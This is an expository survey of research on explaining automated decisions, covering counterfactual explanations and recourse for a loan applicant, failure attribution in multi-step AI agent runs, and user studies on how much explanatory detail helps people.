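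## Which counterfactual should a system offer?

Knowing what caused the refusal doesn't necessarily tell Ana how to get a loan. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to her application that would have changed the decision. Under Rule A, the bank could write "If you had asked for a smaller loan, we would have approved you" or "If you had no missed payment on record, we would have approved you." Both statements are true, so the bank needs another criterion to choose between them.

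### Searching for the nearest approved application

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Their method searches for an altered input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- *f(x′)* is the model's output for the altered input, and *y′* is the output the person wants. The squared difference between them is zero when the altered input gets the desired result.
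- *d(x, x′)* is the distance between the real input x and the altered one.
- *λ* sets how much the first term counts compared with the second. The program keeps raising it until the output is close enough to y′.

Which counterfactual is closest depends on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, which measures how much the input typically varies between people, and adding up the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs.

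They tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For a student with a slightly above-average prediction, they asked what would have made the prediction exactly average. With an unscaled squared distance, the student's earlier grade average fell from 3.1 to 1.5 and the exam score barely changed. With the suggested distance, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score fell from 39 to 34. For another student, the unscaled distance produced an impossible grade average of −1.6.

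For Black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white. Nobody can act on that, but it shows that the network's predictions depended on race.

The suggested distance doesn't work for Ana. Most applicants have no missed payment and most ask for small loans, so the median absolute deviation of both facts is zero, and we can't divide by it. If we divide by the standard deviations instead (0.30 for the payment and 0.49 for the loan), removing the missed payment is a change of 3.3 and asking for a small loan is a change of 2.0.

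### Choosing among true counterfactuals

Later researchers added other criteria, such as changing few inputs, keeping the altered input realistic, offering a variety of counterfactuals, and suggesting only feasible changes. The table applies some of these to Ana's case.

| Altered application | Facts changed | Distance | Real applicants like this, per 1,000 | Open to Ana now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
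| No missed payment, large loan | 1 | 3.3 | 360 | No |
| Missed payment, small loan | 1 | 2.0 | 60 | Yes |
| No missed payment, small loan | 2 | 5.4 | 540 | No |

Under Rule A, the bank would approve all three. The first two tie for the fewest changes. The smaller loan is the closest to Ana's actual application, but it comes last if "realistic" means resembling many real applicants. It is also the most feasible, because it is the only change she can make now. The bank could also offer variety by telling her about both single changes. Wachter and colleagues thought a varied set would often be more helpful than the nearest counterfactual alone.

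Under Rule B, the bank would approve only the third application, which Ana can't submit because of her missed payment. A program that considers only feasible changes would find nothing to suggest. The bank should tell her that it found no feasible change, rather than advise her to borrow less.

### When one change causes another

The search treats each input as if it could change by itself, but changing one may change others. The nearest approved set of inputs may therefore be impossible or needlessly hard to reach. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) proposed searching instead for the *actions* that would change the decision with the least effort, taking into account how those actions affect other inputs. Recourse is a change the affected person could make to get a different decision.

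In their example, a bank approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her savings reaches $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, so her total is $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual might tell her to earn $25,000 more or save $5,000 more. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise would also increase her savings. The method calculates the effect in three steps:

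1. It works out what is particular to her. Thirty per cent of her salary is $22,500, so she has $2,500 more in savings than the equation predicts.
2. It sets her salary to a new value, such as $85,000.
3. It recalculates her savings as 30% of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, which makes $28,000.

Her total is now $85,000 plus $140,000, exactly the amount she needs, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. The raise takes her further from her original application than $5,000 more in savings would, but it takes about half the effort by Karimi and colleagues' measure. The example ignores the time the extra savings would take to build up.

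Knock-on effects can also make a suggestion fail. If Ana asks for less and puts the rest of her spending on a credit card, a bank that also counts card debt might refuse her again.

Karimi and colleagues also distinguish facts about a person that can change from those the person can change directly. People can't set their own credit score, but it may rise if they save more. A program should allow for such a change without listing it as an action for the person to take.

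They tested their causal method on 50 people whom models trained on German credit data had classed as risky. Actions based on ordinary counterfactuals took 39% more effort on average with one kind of model and 65% more with another. For one man, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years, while the causal method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. The causal method was bound to do at least as well, because it searched for the action that took the least effort under the same causal model and effort measure used to score it. The percentages show how much effort it could save people if the causal model is right, and the researchers partly estimated that model from the data.

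A bank seldom has a complete causal model of its applicants' lives. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a proof that recourse can't be guaranteed without one. It also describes a method that finds changes with a high probability of success when the bank knows only which inputs affect which others, not by how much.

### Who decides what counts as near?

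Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that explanations which highlight a few inputs rest on four assumptions that often fail:

- *Changing an input corresponds to a clear action.* Someone told to earn more might change jobs, but this would reset her length of employment, which the model may also use. If the explanation didn't mention length of employment, she could follow the advice and still be refused.
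- *The training data show how different changes compare.* One lender's data might make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another's might make it equivalent to $10,000. Neither figure says how hard each change would be for a particular applicant.
- *The decision can be separated from the rest of a person's life.* An applicant who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in her old one to improve her credit application.
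- *The model is stable, its outcomes are binary, and moving an input in the suggested direction always helps.* Lenders retrain their models, and they set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans.

Whoever generates the explanation must make these choices, and Barocas and colleagues warn that this gives lenders a new kind of power. A lender could describe how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most, and an applicant might not realise that a cheaper loan was possible. A bank that preferred to make large loans could tell Ana only about the missed payment, leaving her unaware that it would approve a smaller loan today. An explanation that mentions only what is easy to change could also hide a model's reliance on race, as it would have for the law students.

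Wachter and colleagues had already said that the choice of distance measure should take account of the person's capabilities and which inputs can change. According to Barocas and colleagues, they also argued that a counterfactual should be a promise, so if Ana does what the bank suggested, it should approve her even if it has since changed its model. This would protect Ana if the model is retrained, but it wouldn't help her if the suggestion was bad.

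A lender could also ask applicants about their circumstances. But to give good advice, it might need to know about their health, family and plans, so it would have to intrude on their privacy to respect their choices. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox.

Offering several counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, avoids much of this problem because applicants can use what they know about their own lives without sharing it with the lender. Barocas and colleagues object that enough answers could reveal the model, so firms may refuse to provide them. Ana could work out the bank's whole rule by trying four applications, which may be a disadvantage for the bank but would give her exactly the information she needs.

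Barocas and colleagues recommend that lenders at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty for lenders to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client. Disclosure alone would let people spot a self-serving method but wouldn't stop a lender from using one.

### Do the criteria match what people want?

Experiments support the complaint that distance in the data is a poor measure of effort. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people pairs of changes that would get an imaginary applicant a loan. The participants chose the nearer change 63.81% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers had also weighted each input by how hard they thought it was to change, and participants chose the option these weights favoured only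 36.29% of the time. The two figures add up to about 100% because the two measures disagreed on every pair, so neither figure shows how well its measure would do on ordinary pairs.

Participants also disagreed with one another. One ranked credit score as the second-easiest of five things to change, and another ranked it as the hardest. Both ranked the loan amount as the easiest, but a third would rather move from a private-sector job to a government one than borrow less.

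Choudhury and colleagues ran a second study with 41 people over two days. They tested a model that gives each person their own weights and rules out any change larger than that person would accept. It predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy. The choices were still about imaginary loans, and a bank would have to question each applicant to learn the weights.

Asking people for their preferences may be worthwhile even if it doesn't lead to better advice. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites evidence that people are more satisfied when they can state their preferences, although following those preferences doesn't consistently make them like the result more.

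*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven standard measures with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals about whether mushrooms were poisonous, people's levels of obesity, and heart disease. Across all 85, six of the measures, including the number and size of the changes, had correlations below 0.1 with overall ratings. The seventh, which measures how much closer the altered case is to its new category than to any other, had a correlation of 0.31. Combining the measures didn't reliably predict the ratings either.

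The correlations differed between topics. For mushrooms, Liedeker and colleagues concluded that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. But participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the researchers don't mention reversing it, so people may have preferred more and larger changes. With at most 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. It still gives designers little reason to assume that people will prefer a counterfactual because it scores well on these measures.

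### Do counterfactuals help people more than other explanations?

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, asked people to choose between counterfactuals and lists of the most important inputs. In their second study, with 960 people, counterfactuals were clearly less popular than the lists when the bank had approved the loan. For small loans, counterfactuals scored −0.92 on a scale where 0 is the average of the three formats tested, while the two kinds of list scored 0.04 and 0.87. After refusals, counterfactuals scored −0.15 and the lists scored 0.04 and 0.12, but these differences weren't statistically significant. So people no longer clearly disliked counterfactuals after a refusal, but they didn't prefer them either. Participants were choosing on behalf of an imaginary customer, and someone who had just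 been refused a loan might choose differently.

People may want more specific advice than a counterfactual gives. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) showed 165 people explanations of loan decisions and of predictions that employees would resign. Participants considered explanations that recommended specific actions more useful for changing the outcome than counterfactuals. For example, "ask for more hours" is an action that could help someone meet the counterfactual "earn $5,000 more". Participants could not try out the advice, so the study measured only how useful it seemed.

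Four psychological experiments published in 2023 compared counterfactuals with causal explanations that had the same content. Participants read 16 decisions by an app that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. One group read counterfactuals, such as that an empty stomach would have put a driver over the limit, while another read the matching causal explanations, such as that a full stomach had kept him under it. Other participants saw equivalent cases about the safety of unfamiliar chemicals. Everyone then judged 16 new cases without explanations.

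In the first experiment, 177 people predicted the app's decisions. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful, but the two kinds of explanation led to equally accurate predictions. Accuracy averaged 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases were about themselves and decided whether to drive or handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app more often overall. Their agreement was about 15 percentage points higher on cases the app considered safe, but about 8 points lower on cases it considered unsafe. Counterfactuals may therefore have worked partly by making people more willing to go ahead. In the last two experiments, the app's decisions were all wrong, and counterfactuals had no significant advantage in helpfulness or accuracy.

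An explanation that helps someone change one decision may teach them less about the system. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 adults in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them credit. Each of four groups received a different explanation or none. Two questions tested whether participants knew how to improve their chances by changing the loan's amount or length, and two others tested whether they could predict the effect of other changes.

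| Explanation | Correct answers about what to do (out of 2) | Correct answers about other changes (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Importance of each input (Shapley values) | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 1.05 | 0.56 |
| The full points system | 1.36 | 1.22 |

Counterfactuals more than doubled the first score but reduced the second, which came from a pair of questions about property and past approvals, below that of people who received no explanation. The counterfactuals covered only the amount and length of the loan, and John-Mathews suggests that they drew attention away from everything else.

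Some of the correct answers were also surprising. After the algorithm refused them 1,500 euros, participants had to ask for 3,500 rather than 1,000 to improve their chances. Common sense would have misled anyone without an explanation, which probably made the counterfactuals look more useful than they would be for an ordinary lending rule.

People who saw the full points system did best on both tests, although it came from a simpler model than the neural network used for the counterfactuals and Shapley values. Few models are simple enough to explain in full, but Ana's bank could state Rule A in one sentence: "We refuse large loans to people with a missed payment on record." Ana could then work out both counterfactuals herself.

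## Which step should an agent cite after a long run of actions?

Ana's refusal was a single decision, but an AI agent may take dozens of actions in a row, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages. Each action changes what the agent has to work with next. An early mistake may do harm only because later steps build on it, and a later step may still correct it.

Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that explanation methods designed for single decisions can show which inputs led an agent to choose an action, but not how the action served the agent's long-term objective. Researchers who work on planning software have often instead used causal links, which record how one action in a plan contributes to another.

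### One fault and three candidate steps

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to add a discount for orders of 100 euros or more. At step 3, the agent misreads the specification and notes that the discount is for orders *over* 100 euros. It writes the code from this note. At step 9, it writes a test that passes only if an order of exactly 100 euros gets no discount. The code passes, and at step 20 the agent ships it. The next customer who spends exactly 100 euros pays full price.

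Assume the agent misreads one specification in ten, and a correct reading always leads to correct code. The agent rereads the specification when it writes tests, so it notices 19 out of 20 misreadings. Once its tests pass, it ships the code 98% of the time.

| Rule for choosing a step | Step chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Latest cause | 20, shipping the code | Without it, the fault would not have reached a customer |
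| Earliest correctable error | 3, misreading the specification | A correct reading would have led to correct code |
| Least expected step | 9, writing the wrong test | It follows 5% of misreadings, while 10% of readings are wrong |

Citing step 20 is little help to a developer, because the agent was right to ship code that had passed its tests. People would still tend to favour that step because they prefer recent events. The fault came from step 3, and the agent didn't catch it because of step 9. The chance of a faulty release was about 0.5% before step 3, 4.9% after it and 98% after step 9.

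Which step is least expected depends on the agent's habits. If it wrote tests from its own notes, a misreading would almost certainly lead to a wrong test, and step 3 would be the least expected. Here, the agent could cite both errors in one sentence: "I read 'or more' as 'over' at step 3, and my test at step 9 repeated the mistake."

### Why a planner chose an action

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (2025), Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues apply Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause to agents that plan using a Markov decision process. This is a model of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each transition. The software uses the model to calculate a policy, which assigns an action to every state.

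Their example is a self-driving car that has stopped behind a truck for a long time. A passenger may wonder whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to overtake, or having a technical problem. Nashed and colleagues treat the planner's own calculation as a causal model, which lets them look for two kinds of cause:

- *Features of the current situation.* They can test whether the car would still wait if there were no oncoming traffic, for instance.
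- *Rewards, probabilities and the values of future states.* The planner estimates how good later states would be and uses these estimates to choose what to do now. In this causal model, influence therefore runs from later states back to the present action.

To score the causes, they use an algorithm called MeanRESP:

1. It picks a candidate cause, which can be one variable or several.
2. It changes some of the other variables and checks that the agent would still choose the same action.
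3. It changes the candidate as well. If the agent would now choose a different action, the candidate earns credit.
4. It divides this credit by one plus the number of other variables it changed, and averages the results over many such trials.

The division comes from the basic responsibility score. For large models, the algorithm samples trials at random. Nashed and colleagues show that without the check in step 2 and the division in step 4, the expected result is a scaled Shapley value. They describe their score as a Shapley value weighted by distance, because it gives less credit when the alternative is further from what happened.

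MeanRESP also works on classifiers, so we can try it on Ana's missed payment. In half of the trials, we remove only the missed payment. In the other half, we first set the loan to large or small at random.

| Rule | Scaled Shapley value | MeanRESP |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Under Rule B, removing only the missed payment never changes the decision. When we also reset the loan, the decision changes only if the loan has become small, which happens in a quarter of all trials. MeanRESP halves the credit for these trials because each needed one other change, so it separates the two rules more sharply than the Shapley value does. It doesn't help the bank choose between the two facts, because the large loan gets the same scores as the missed payment under each rule.

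Nashed and colleagues also ran two user studies. In the first, people significantly preferred the framework's explanations to those from existing rules of thumb. The second examined whether the kind of explanation people preferred depended on how much control they had over a self-driving car. But preferring an explanation doesn't show that someone understands the planner better.

The framework can explain why an agent chose an action but not why the action turned out as it did. If it could be applied to the coding agent, it might show that the agent shipped the code because the tests had passed, but it could not explain why a customer then paid too much.

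It also works best when the planner's model is available. *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced CEMA, a system that needs only some way of predicting what might happen next. CEMA uses the predictions to simulate many alternative courses of events, then identifies and ranks the main causes of an agent's decision, much as the effect size model scored Ana's two facts across imagined applications. A developer would usually have to run a coding agent again to simulate alternatives for it.

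### Citing what an action makes possible

People often explain an agent's action by what it allows the agent to do next. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Madumal and colleagues showed 30 people AI agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II and collected 240 written explanations of what the agents did. Most referred to a future action that depended on the current one. One participant wrote that an agent needs an army to attack and can get one by training marines.

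Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water that can freeze, and someone slips on the ice the next day. Madumal and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which later action the current one would enable, and combined its predictions with a causal model and decision trees that approximated the agent's policy. A study with 90 people and three tasks measured how well people could predict the agent's actions and how satisfied they were with the explanations. The explanations produced by this method did better than two other kinds.

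The 240 explanations may overstate how often people think this way, because participants had to predict the agent's next action just before writing each one. Citing a future action is also more useful during a run than after a failure. If a developer interrupts the coding agent at step 9, "I'm writing this test so that I can ship the code once it passes" is a good answer. But once the customer has overpaid, the developer needs to know what went wrong.

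### Finding the decisive error

*Failure attribution* means working out which step caused a run to fail and, if several agents worked together, which agent was responsible. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the *decisive error step* as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. For the coding agent, this is step 3.

Much of this research uses Who&When, a 2025 dataset of failed runs labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026), the dataset has 126 runs from automatically generated systems, averaging 8.7 steps, and 58 from hand-built systems, averaging 51.6. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that the first language models tested on it identified the right step at most about 14% of the time.

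By October 2026, DeFA had raised this to 52.7%. The table shows results for DeFA and seven other methods, all of which Deng and colleagues tested with the language model GLM-5.2.

| Method | Who&When, agent | Who&When, step | Who&When Pro, agent | Who&When Pro, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole transcript at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Best of the seven on each measure | 63.6% | 43.5% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
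| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

DeFA first has a language model map which steps used the instructions or results of earlier ones. The model then looks for suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it led to, and picks the decisive step. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared it with a second ranking and overlooked *Demon Slayer*. The final answer, at step 19, gave the number of films on both lists as five instead of six. DeFA chose step 16 because the table was correct and the final answer only repeated the mistake.

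The last two columns come from Who&When Pro, a newer and larger dataset. *Who&When Pro* describes how the researchers replayed part of a successful run exactly and then inserted one error. They kept only the runs that this error turned from success to failure, according to *ReCast* (2026). They therefore know which error caused the failure, whereas the original labels depend on someone's judgement. But inserted errors may also be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes, which might be one reason for the higher scores.

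High accuracy can also reflect how people wrote the labels. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on some sets of failures. In most of these runs, the agent gave up when it could still have reached the goal, and by convention annotators label the step where the agent stopped as the failure.

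In one collection of 596 failures in simulated customer service, replay could confirm in only 66 that an action had put the goal out of reach. On failures of this kind, always naming the last step did little better than chance. When an agent has simply stopped too soon, there may be no mistaken action to cite, and the useful explanation is what it left undone.

### Why reruns give noisy answers

DeFA estimates from a transcript whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure, but it doesn't test the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from a transcript alone whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They recommend restoring the agent to an earlier point, changing one thing in the history it sees, and letting it continue.

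One rerun isn't enough, because a language model usually chooses its next action partly at random. A developer has to compare how often the run fails with and without the change, and a few reruns give only an imprecise estimate. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, five reruns will give a measured success rate of 20% or less, or 80% or more, over a third of the time.

Another problem, Shah points out, is that when we let an agent choose again at one step, it also makes new choices at every later step. The table shows what would happen if we reran the coding agent many times from each of several steps, keeping everything before that step unchanged.

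| Step where the agent chooses again | Runs that still ship the fault |
|---|---|
| 2, listing the files | 0.5% |
| 3, reading the specification | 0.5% |
| 9, writing the test | 4.9% |
| 20, shipping the code | 98% |

Listing the files at step 2 had nothing to do with the fault, but going back to that step gives the agent another chance to read the specification correctly. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a detectable difference. For the coding agent, this is step 9, the last good chance to save the run, although the trouble began with the decisive error at step 3.

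If two errors cause a failure only in combination, like Ana's two facts under Rule A, Shah uses Shapley values to divide the credit between them. In an artificial test, two such errors received 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step received about zero. Shah checked the method only on artificial cases like this, where the right answer was known in advance.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often agents recover by luck. They collected 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, choosing tasks on which the agents failed repeatedly. Thirteen language models each read the runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement action and, for comparison, five times after repeating its original action.

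When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded without any correction. They therefore subtract the success rate of the comparison reruns from each model's score. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

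In one 44-step run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Replacing the email led to success in all five reruns, compared with one in five when the agent repeated the original. Another model changed a refund at step 42 instead, and none of its reruns succeeded, although three of five did with the original refund. A late step was the best to change here, but making one model always choose the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the best step for a repair need not be the earliest cause of the failure.

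Reruns can also mislead if the saved copy of the agent's situation is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this using a fixed set of instructions instead of a language model, so that the agent itself added no randomness. When some of its tools failed at random 5% of the time, restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of 24 cases. When the failure rate was 20%, they did so in 20 of 24.

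The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. They lacked the program's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, every copy matched the original run. The final results had been the same even before this fix, so it isn't clear how much such gaps affect the explanation of real failures.

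To test the effect of the misreading, the developer must also restart the coding agent before step 3, with both its files and its notes restored. If she only corrects the note just before step 9, the faulty code from the earlier steps is still there, so the rerun shows only the note's effect from then on. With real tools, restoring the earlier state may be impossible, because a rerun can't unsend an email or take back a refund.

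## How many causes and how much detail help people?

A developer who has traced the discount fault to steps 3 and 9 of the coding agent's run still has to decide how much of this to tell the shop. Ana's bank has to make the same decision about its letter. Researchers have often compared shorter explanations with longer ones, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things:

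- *Liking.* Does Ana find the letter clear, satisfying and trustworthy?
- *Understanding.* After reading it, could she predict what the bank would decide about other applications? Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone make such predictions.
- *Decisions.* Does she then do something sensible, such as asking for less or checking her credit record?

An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Many studies measure only liking. Winikoff's trust scores, which were lower after full explanations than after contrastive ones, count as a measure of liking.

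### One cause or several?

The best-known evidence that people prefer explanations with fewer causes comes from *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007). Lombrozo told students about an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, while two other diseases each caused one. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% thought the single disease was the most satisfying explanation.

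This might just be good reasoning, since catching one disease is usually more likely than catching two. So in a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many aliens had each disease. The students took these numbers into account, but as a group they behaved as if the single disease were about four times as likely as the numbers implied. Even when the pair of diseases was ten times as likely, over a third of the students still chose the single disease. They stopped preferring it only when the evidence for two diseases was unambiguous.

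The students in Lombrozo's experiments were choosing between competing explanations of what had happened, whereas a bank that knows its own rule is choosing how many true causes to mention. The experiments therefore don't show that Ana would prefer a letter that gives only one cause, but they give some reason to worry that she would accept such a letter too readily.

People often prefer more causes when they rate everyday explanations. In a study by Zemla and colleagues, 235 people rated 24 explanations of legal, historical and other public questions from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. Explanations with more separate causes got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.64), and so did longer ones (0.60). Longer explanations also tended to be better written, and neither link was statistically significant once the researchers controlled for writing quality. But the Psychonomic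 Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes a controlled follow-up in which people preferred explanations that gave two causal mechanisms together to those that gave only one of them.

Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. Under Rule A, the bank would have to cite both facts to make Ana's refusal seem inevitable. Under Rule B, either fact would be enough, but if the letter cited only the large loan, Ana might apply for a smaller one and be refused again. Someone who wants to change a decision may therefore need to know about more causes than it takes to account for it.

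The preference for simplicity also depends on what people are explaining. *Opponent uses of simplicity and complexity in causal explanation* (2017) reports that it is stronger for systems that always behave the same way than for those involving chance, and stronger for physical systems than for social ones. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found the strongest preference when people had two independent effects to explain, as with Treda's symptoms. The preference was modest when two causes together produced a single effect, and with another causal structure people preferred the more complex explanation. A refusal is a single effect, so the strong preference in the alien task may not apply to it.

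### What extra detail costs

People take longer to use more detailed explanations. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), participants checked whether a system's output was consistent with its input and an explanation. Anything that made the explanation more complex slowed them down and made them less satisfied. New concepts and extra lines slowed them more than longer lines or repeated terms did.

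A follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), found a similar pattern for explanations written as sets of rules. New concepts slowed people most, followed by overall length, while repetition had little effect. Designers of such rules had often tried to minimise repetition, but these results suggest that limiting new concepts and length matters more.

A bank could make the mistake of introducing a new concept to shorten an explanation. Suppose it defined "risk band D" as a missed payment combined with a large request, and told Ana that it refuses everyone in band D. The term might be useful to staff who use it all day, but Ana would have to learn it just to understand one letter from the bank.

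Participants in these experiments took longer over complex explanations but did not necessarily understand them less well. The researchers expected that, under a time limit, complex explanations would lead to errors instead of delays. Someone reading a letter at home has no time limit but may give up before the end.

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that people's satisfaction with a counterfactual depended little on its complexity and more on whether it seemed feasible, trustworthy and complete. Complexity may matter more when people must check an output against every line of an explanation, because they notice each extra line, whereas people who only rate the explanation can skim it.

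### Soundness and completeness

An explanation can simplify a system by leaving causes out or by describing them inaccurately. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the two. *Completeness* is how much of the system the explanation describes ("the whole truth"), and *soundness* is how truthful each part of the explanation is about the system ("nothing but the truth").

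Kulesza and colleagues tested both with a music recommender. It found artists whom similar listeners liked, then picked songs by those artists using 100 decision trees, which are branching series of questions about features such as loudness and tempo. Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the program had chosen it. The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting the number of incorrect statements about the program from the number of correct ones.

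| Soundness and completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Three of the top four scores |
| Medium, medium | One simplified tree | 10 | No | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High, low | A sample of the real trees | 5 | No | Among the lowest scores |
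| Low, high | A single feature, such as loudness | 15 | Yes | Second-highest average |

The fullest explanations produced the best understanding, although the researchers had expected them to overwhelm people and the medium ones to strike the best balance. The two groups given highly complete explanations also rated the benefits of studying them higher, relative to the effort, than the other groups did.

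Soundness without completeness was less useful. People who saw the real trees expressed an average of 7.0 doubts and questions, compared with 3.3 for the others. But low soundness damaged trust. The three lowest trust ratings came from people whose explanations reduced each choice to one feature, and one of them couldn't understand why the program kept citing loudness.

These patterns are tentative and need further testing, because each group had only four or five people. The scoring may also have favoured the complete explanations, because people with more facts about the program in front of them had more correct things to say. And a researcher questioned participants throughout, so they had more reason to read the explanations than most users do.

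The study also gives little reason to think that users can tell a designer what is wrong with an explanation. People gave explanations nearly the same scores for accuracy as for completeness, even when the explanations were high on one and low on the other.

Every participant also believed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they all had a full list of its inputs. Ana might suspect that her age or postcode counted against her. The bank could rule out all such suspicions without listing them by writing that only her payment record and the size of the loan affected the decision.

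An incomplete explanation can also lead readers to an unsound conclusion. "We refused you because of a missed payment" is true under Rule A, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the bank refuses everyone who has missed one. The table shows how well people with different beliefs about Rule A would predict the bank's decisions on the 1,000 applicants from the first section.

| What the reader believes | Correct predictions per 1,000 |
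|---|---|
| The bank refuses large loans to people who have missed a payment | 1,000 |
| The bank approves everyone | 960 |
| The bank refuses everyone who has missed a payment | 940 |
| The bank refuses everyone who asks for a large loan | 640 |

Someone who overgeneralised from the missed payment would make worse predictions than someone who didn't know the rule and always guessed "approve". Overgeneralising from the large loan would be far worse, because many more people ask for large loans than miss payments. Stating the rule avoids both mistakes.

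### Details that connect the causes

A list of causes can be complete and still leave people unsure how the causes fit together. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, studied this with a program that draws conclusions by logic, for example that a ship is fishing illegally. The program records every fact and inference behind each conclusion. Blom and colleagues shortened these records by removing up to three kinds of detail:

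- trivial logical steps, such as restating a fact that a user had entered;
- the rules that connect the facts to a conclusion;
- background knowledge, such as the locations of ports.

They then asked people to rate shorter and longer versions side by side, and analysed the answers of 111 of them. People generally rated the longer version higher, but keeping the trivial steps made no significant difference, and many found those steps repetitive. For example, one longer explanation of the program's heatwave prediction included the fact that 35 degrees is more than 25, which readers considered too obvious to mention.

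People were more positive about the connecting rules. One participant found the explanation for a fog forecast "disjointed" without them, because it listed weather conditions but didn't explain how they led to fog. One of five defence experts who also took part needed the rule for illegal fishing, because the legal definition doesn't require anyone to catch a fish.

Blom and colleagues concluded that satisfaction depended more on coherence, meaning how well the causes link together, than on length. Their evidence came partly from comments, and ratings did not differ significantly between a version that kept the rules and one that kept the background knowledge instead. But Zemla and colleagues had also found that people rated explanations much higher when the parts fitted together, with a correlation of 0.82.

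*CausalXRL* (2026) gives a small example, using diagrams of what caused AI agents' behaviour. Participants rated whether the diagrams contained enough information, giving local causal models an average of 4.38 and a global causal graph an average of 3.75. The global graph did not show the effect of each link, and one participant wanted at least a general idea of the direction of the effects.

Ana's bank could write, "You missed a payment eight months ago. You asked for a large loan." This gives both causes, but it is equally true under Rule A and Rule B. Stating the rule in one sentence would take no more words and would also show how the causes are connected.

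### Liking one format and learning from another

People can prefer one explanation and learn more from another even when both contain the same information. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) showed 231 people the rules that a simulated self-driving car followed on a motorway. Each person saw the rules in one of four formats: a decision tree, a plain paragraph, a simplified and indented text, or a short computer program. All four were sound and complete.

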